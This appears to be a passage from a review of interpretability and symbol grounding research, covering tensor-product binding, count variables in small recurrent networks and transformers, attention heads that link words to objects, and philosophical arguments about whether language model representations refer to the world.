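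The text was also unlike ordinary writing. The sentences for the full-stop experiments came from templates with 80 occupations and a small set of verbs. For GPT-OSS, the researchers used only words that the model processes as single tokens. A person can list the fillers and roles in "The spy helped the poet", but they are much less clear in a sarcastic remark or a vague promise.

A formula that fits a network well may include structure the network lacks. If a network records only positions from the left, for example, a formula with positions from both ends could match it perfectly by ignoring the distance from the right. To find the simplest adequate description, researchers would have to remove roles until accuracy fell, which McCoy and colleagues did not attempt. Several rival proposals for binding vectors, including Wattenberg and Viégas's x + Ay, are also special cases of the general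 formula, so a good fit doesn't show which one a network uses.

DISCOVER also doesn't explain how networks produce these vectors when most networks contain no operation that computes a tensor product. McCoy and colleagues compare their work to describing a finished feather without studying how feathers grow.

This gap matters because networks often handle new combinations badly. Kim and Linzen found that networks trained on "hedgehog" only as a subject often made mistakes when it appeared as an object. Yet the hidden states in these experiments have separate parts for words and roles. McCoy and colleagues suggest that a network may develop this structure only for combinations in its training data. The formula's success with pairings it wasn't fitted to is consistent with that, because the network had already been trained on those pairings. Separate parts for familiar combinations therefore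 don't guarantee the systematicity that Fodor and Pylyshyn required.

### Number variables in small networks

In *Emergent Symbol-like Number Variables in Artificial Neural Networks*, Grant, Goodman and McClelland (2025) looked for variables like those in a computer program inside networks that had learned to match quantities. Each network received between 1 and 20 items, then a signal, and had to produce the same number of responses and then stop. It never received a symbol for any number. The researchers left the quantities 4, 9, 14 and 17 out of training and analysed only networks that exceeded 99 per cent accuracy in tests that included them.

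A simple program for this task needs two variables. "Count" goes up by one with each item and down by one with each response, and "phase" records whether the signal has come. To test whether a network stores a count, Grant and colleagues searched for a part of the hidden state that they could exchange between two sequences. Suppose the network has received three items in one sequence. In another, it has received one item and given one response, so it is about to stop. If that part of the hidden state holds the count, copying it from the first sequence into the second should make the network give three more responses and then stop.

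They allowed two kinds of map between the hidden state and the variables. A rotation keeps the count and the phase at right angles, so they don't overlap. A general linear map can also stretch and skew the space, which lets them overlap. The table shows how often exchanging the count had exactly the predicted effect in two types of recurrent network, GRUs and LSTMs. The items and the responses were different tokens in one version of the task and the same token in the other.

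| Network and map | Different tokens, % | Same token, % |
|---|---|---|
| GRU, rotation | 94.6 | 37.0 |
| GRU, linear map | 99.1 | 99.1 |
| LSTM, rotation | 99.3 | 95.8 |
| LSTM, linear map | 99.3 | 99.2 |

With different tokens, both types of network match the program closely. With the same token, the GRU matches it only under the more flexible map. In one such GRU, the hidden states moved mainly along a line, in the same direction in both phases. Their speed during the response phase and their stopping point depended on the number of items. This doesn't look like a count going up and then down, and Grant and colleagues don't conclude that these GRUs have a separate count as the others do. Even so, the linear map gives researchers a count they can change with predictable results.

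The flexible map also fitted a rival program that counts items and responses separately and stops when the totals are equal. In the same GRUs, exchanging those two variables worked 97.4 and 98.1 per cent of the time. The two programs are closely related, because subtracting one total from the other gives the single count. The map fitted a third program less well, reaching only 89.4 per cent in a GRU of this kind. Using only linear maps therefore rules out some false interpretations but may not distinguish between programs whose variables are linear combinations of each other.

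Even where the match was close, the count was not fully discrete. Exchanges failed more often when the numbers were large or far apart, whereas a program's variable works equally well for 2 and 19. People also make more mistakes with larger numbers in many tasks. The networks may have had more practice with small numbers, since they pass through them before reaching larger ones. Grant and colleagues call such variables "symbol-like" because they work like symbols but with graded reliability.

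Individual neurons were a poor guide to the count. In a 20-dimensional LSTM, the activations of two neurons closely followed the count, and someone who looked only at correlations might have labelled both "count". When the researchers exchanged both neurons' activations, the network behaved as predicted only 39.9 per cent of the time. Other neurons encoded the rest of the count, and many of them also helped to represent the phase.

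Small transformers did the same task without keeping a count. Swapping the supposed count had the predicted effect only 11 to 13 per cent of the time. When Grant and colleagues replaced the whole hidden state at the latest token with one from another sequence, the behaviour of one group of two-layer transformers did not change 96.4 per cent of the time. These models largely recompute the total at each step, in effect adding one for every item and subtracting one for every response, though some also rely on the tokens' positions.

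The researchers proved that a transformer with too few layers has to do something like this. Each update of a running total depends on the previous one and requires another layer, so two layers are too few to count 20 items one after another. A model can get around this limit by writing out intermediate steps, which lets it read the running total back as new input.

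## How language models tie words to what they refer to

A network can keep track of which animal is chasing which without having anything that connects the word "dog" to dogs. Harnad's symbol grounding problem (1990) is about that connection. In a concept bottleneck model, people or other models supply the connection by labelling examples, but a language model learns from text in which nobody marks what the words stand for. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the field as deeply divided over whether language models understand what they read and write. It is easier to test whether a network trained only to predict the next word learns to link a word to the thing it names.

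### One word in two forms

*The Mechanistic Emergence of Symbol Grounding in Language Models* (Wu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) used transcripts of conversations with young children that include both speech and notes about what is happening, such as a child taking a book from its mother. The researchers gave each word two separate entries in the model's vocabulary, one for the notes and one for speech. At the start of training, the two entries for "book" are as unrelated as those for "book" and "giraffe", so the model has to learn any link between them.

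Researchers trained small models from scratch and tested them on short scenes that were not in the training data. In one scene, a note records that a child asked for a new book, and the child then says "I love this". They measured the probability the model gave to "book" as the next spoken word. They then replaced the book in the note with another object, such as a toy, and measured again.

Their measure is surprisal, minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the word. The link between the two forms is

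information gain = surprisal with the wrong object − surprisal with the right object.

If "book" has a probability of 2 per cent after the note about a book and 0.5 per cent after the note about a toy, its surprisal is 3.91 in the first case and 5.30 in the second, so the gain is 1.39. Wu and colleagues averaged the gain over 100 common nouns, with ten scenes for each noun and the other 99 nouns as wrong objects. In transformers, surprisal fell steadily during training when the note was about the right object, but soon levelled off at a high value when it was about a wrong one.

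### Ruling out co-occurrence

A model could show this effect just because notes about books and talk about books tend to appear close together. To check, Wu and colleagues counted how many 512-token stretches of the training data contained both forms of each noun, then calculated how much of the variation in gain across nouns these counts explained. The share explained rose sharply early in training and then fell, although the gain kept growing. They conclude that the models first use co-occurrence and later rely on something richer.

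That conclusion is too strong, because the counts could also stop predicting the gains once the model has learned every noun well. Suppose both forms of "book" appear together in 5,000 stretches and both forms of "giraffe" in 200. Early on, the model has learned only the link for "book", so the counts predict the gains. If 200 stretches are eventually enough for "giraffe", the gains become equal and the counts no longer predict them, even though the model learned both links from co-occurrence. A better test would use nouns whose two forms never appear in the same stretch, so that the model could link them only through the similar words around each form.

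The effect also depends on the type of network. It appeared in Mamba-2, a state-space model that reads text in order while updating a fixed-size summary, but not in LSTMs that read in one direction. The LSTMs' gains barely grew, and co-occurrence explained more and more of the differences between nouns. Wu and colleagues point out that an LSTM compresses everything it has read into a running state and can't look up an earlier item by its content. But Mamba-2 compresses too, so compression can't be the whole explanation. Grant and colleagues' LSTMs could keep a count, but that takes only one number, whereas here the network has to keep any of 100 objects available for later use.

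### Heads that carry the object to the word

To find out how a 12-layer transformer makes the link, the researchers estimated how much the information that each attention head moved between positions affected the prediction. The flow from the object in the note to the position just before the spoken word was weak early in training and later peaked in layers 7 to 9. They also trained maps that turn the hidden state at each layer into a prediction. Predictions of the word from the early layers remained poor even late in training.

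Two kinds of attention head seemed to be involved. Gather heads, mostly in layers 3 and 4, bring information from earlier tokens to the object's position. Aggregate heads, mostly in layers 7 and 8, carry information from the object's position to the position where the model predicts the word. A head counted as either kind if at least 30 per cent of its estimated influence followed the corresponding route. The average number of aggregate heads grew from 0.07 after 500 training steps to 6.71 after 20,000.

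A second version of the experiment used photographs instead of notes, with speech taken from dialogues in which people asked and answered questions about each picture. A separate network trained only on images turned each photograph into vectors, one for each patch. To create a mismatch, an image generator painted over the object and left the rest of the picture unchanged, so the background, such as a field that suggests a horse, can't explain any difference between the two conditions. The transformers again gave the word a higher probability when the object was present, though the effect was somewhat weaker than with notes.

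The researchers then set the outputs of the chosen heads to zero and, for comparison, did the same to an equal number of random heads in each layer. With photographs, they counted a head as an aggregate head if at least 70 or 90 per cent of the influence it carried from the image came from the patches showing the object. The table gives the average surprisal at the end of training.

| Heads removed | Average number | Surprisal with no heads removed | With random heads removed | With these heads removed |
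|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notes, gather heads | 5.8 | 4.77 | 4.79 | 4.69 |
| Notes, aggregate heads | 6.7 | 4.77 | 4.76 | 5.62 |
| Photographs, aggregate heads (70%) | 34.2 | 7.69 | 8.11 | 8.96 |
| Photographs, aggregate heads (90%) | 12.7 | 7.69 | 7.87 | 8.40 |

With notes, removing the aggregate heads made the right word about 2.3 times less likely, assuming natural logarithms, while removing random heads had almost no effect. Removing the gather heads did no harm, perhaps because the scenes are so simple that the model needs only the object. With photographs, removing random heads did between a quarter and a third as much damage as removing the aggregate heads, so not all of the damage is specific to the link.

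This is good evidence that the aggregate heads help the model use the object to predict the word. The researchers chose the heads by the route their influence takes rather than its size, so the damage was not guaranteed. But setting a head to zero removes everything it does. A more precise intervention would replace only the information the head carries from "book" with the information it would carry from "toy", then check whether the model predicts the spoken word "toy".

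The link is also weak in absolute terms, since a surprisal of 4.77 is a probability of about 0.8 per cent. Many words can follow "I love this", so no model could be certain of "book", but the experiment shows only that the right object makes the word more likely. It does not show that the model reliably names the object. Wu and colleagues found many heads with a similar pattern in LLaVA-1.5-7B, a full-sized model that takes images and text, but did not systematically test them by intervention.

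### Whether notes count as surroundings

In the version with notes, the surroundings are also tokens. With enough parallel texts, someone who knows neither Chinese nor French could match a Chinese character to a French word without knowing what either refers to. The model may be in the same position. Wu and colleagues describe the notes as a proxy for grounding and accept that these experiments can be seen as studies of "symbol binding", or how symbols connect to one another.

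The photographs come closer to Harnad's original proposal, in which a network learns to attach names to copies of what the senses receive. The image vectors depend on what was in front of a camera, not on captions. This still does not meet Harnad's current standard in *Category Learning, Turing Testing, LLMs & Symbol Grounding* (2025), which requires a system to be able to do things with what words refer to, as well as receive input from it and name it.

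### Harnad's view of language models

Harnad distinguishes a verbal Turing test from a robotic one. To pass the verbal test, a machine must use words so much like a person does that people can't tell the difference. To pass the robotic test, it must also act as a person would on the things its words refer to. Harnad thinks that only this ability to act on things grounds words, because learners discover what distinguishes a category by acting on its members and finding out when they are wrong. For example, a child can learn to tell ripe fruit from unripe by biting it.

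Most words don't need this direct grounding. Harnad's blog post *Vector Grounding?* (2023) cites research on the structure of dictionaries, which found that about 1,000 grounded words are enough to define all the others. A person who has grounded those words can learn the rest from language. Blind people, for example, learn a great deal about colour from what sighted people tell them, because they have grounded enough words in their own experience to understand what they hear.

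A language model that has only read text has no such starting set, so Harnad concludes that definitions can't ground its words either, however many it reads. In *Language writ large* (2025), he explains that a person can still learn a new word from the model, as they can from a dictionary, because only the reader's words have to be grounded. Harnad calls the model's success in conversation "cheating" because it relies on a vast amount of text written by people who had grounded their own words.

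Harnad admits that this makes the models' abilities surprising. One of his hunches is that very large collections of sentences come to resemble what they describe. If so, a model could learn a good deal about the structure of the world from the way words are arranged, though Harnad would not count that as grounding.

### How a vector could refer to the world

The philosophers Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière argue in *The Vector Grounding Problem* (first circulated in 2023, final version published in 2026) that text can provide the missing connection. They agree with Harnad that the important link is between a representation and its referent. They call this link referential grounding and distinguish it from links to sensory representations, other words, a conversation partner's understanding and stored facts. Connecting the word "dog" to a mental image of a dog only connects two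 representations and doesn't explain what makes the image about dogs.

Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’*, agrees that only referential grounding is relevant, but argues that the problem remains unsolved.

Coelho Mollo and Millière take their own solution from philosophical theories of representation. An internal state refers to something if it meets two conditions. It must carry information about that thing, and evolution, learning or training must have preserved the state because it carries that information. The second condition makes mistakes possible. Pumping blood is the heart's function because hearts persisted by doing it, so a heart that doesn't pump is malfunctioning. In the same way, a state that persisted because it tracked dogs is wrong when a fox activates it.

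Text can meet the first condition indirectly, because what people write about the world carries traces of it. Most people know of enriched uranium only through others, yet they can refer to it. The second condition is harder to meet. Bender and Koller imagine an octopus that taps a cable between two castaways, learns the patterns in their messages and starts replying in place of each of them. When the octopus sends the word "coconut", the word seems to mean nothing, because the octopus has learned only which signals follow which.

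Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that chatbots learn more than which words usually come next. After a model has learned to predict text, people compare pairs of its answers, and further training makes the preferred kind more likely. If people prefer accurate answers, this training preserves states that help the model describe the world accurately, so its success also depends on accuracy. Grindrod objects that it would be odd if such a minor stage of training determined whether a model's words mean anything. Coelho Mollo and Millière answer that even simple organisms can have states that refer to things, so meaning is not a measure of ability.

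A more serious difficulty is that judges reward what they *believe* to be accurate. If most of them believe a popular myth, training will preserve states that help the model repeat it. Those states might be poor representations of the facts or good representations of what judges accept. Reasoning shortcuts raise the same kind of problem, because correct answers alone don't determine what the symbols mean. Even if judges' beliefs mostly follow the facts, as Coelho Mollo and Millière could reply, that doesn't settle what the states represent when the two diverge.

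They also argue, more tentatively, that predicting text can sometimes be enough. Othello-GPT learned to predict moves in the board game Othello from lists of moves, without being given the rules or shown a board. Nanda and colleagues found directions in its hidden states that record whether each square is empty, held by the current player or held by the opponent. When they edited the hidden states to switch one square from the opponent to the current player, the predicted moves changed to match the altered board.

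These directions pass both tests of a correct name. But an Othello board is an unusually easy case, because the list of moves completely determines it. A sceptic could still argue that the model represents a pattern in the move lists rather than a board. Coelho Mollo and Millière accept that ordinary text has few such strict rules, and claim only that prediction may be enough in limited domains.

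### Cameras and bodies

If training history matters, adding a camera or a body doesn't automatically tie a model's words to what they refer to. CLIP, a model that scores how well images match phrases, is trained only to match pictures with captions, so Coelho Mollo and Millière doubt that its states refer to anything beyond that task. In a robot called SayCan, a language model chooses the actions, but the robot's successes and failures never change the model. In a post for the Brains Blog, Coelho Mollo and Millière find newer systems such as Google's Gemini Robotics more promising, because training connects what these systems perceive and do with whether their actions succeed.

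Their doubt about CLIP is hard to reconcile with their view of Othello-GPT, because tracking dogs helps CLIP match pictures with captions just as tracking the board helps Othello-GPT predict moves. The same question applies to the models that Wu and colleagues trained on photographs, whose states persist because they help predict the words of a dialogue. The theory needs to explain more clearly when success at a training task depends on the world and when it depends only on the data.

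One commenter on the post, Wojciech Kryszak, asked how such a model differs from a simple automatic controller, such as one that regulates temperature, which people also tune until it works. The theory may imply that the controller's states refer in a minimal way, but Coelho Mollo and Millière don't claim that a system whose states refer also understands anything.

### Reference and useful labels

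Harnad rejected the proposal made in *Vector Grounding?* in a reply to the abstract of its first version. He holds that the required causal link is the capacity to recognise and handle the things words refer to, which no text-only model has. The dispute is partly about what "grounding" should mean, but it also concerns evidence, since Harnad's standard requires tests of what a system can do, while Coelho Mollo and Millière's also requires knowing how the system came to be that way.

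By their standard, if an untrained network had exactly the same weights as a trained chatbot by coincidence, its states would refer to nothing, because no training had selected them. They accept this odd consequence, even though the two networks would give the same answers and every intervention would have the same effect on both. Labelling the same unit "uranium" in each network would be equally useful for predicting and changing what it does. Examining a finished network therefore can't establish reference in this sense, and a label can be useful even when the unit refers to nothing.

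A state can also refer to something people have no word for. Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest in their post that models may track features that matter for prediction or reward but don't match human concepts. For example, a unit might track whatever people tend to ask about before a journey, including visas, plug sockets and the weather. It would be tracking something real, but a researcher who saw it respond only to weather forecasts would label it "weather".
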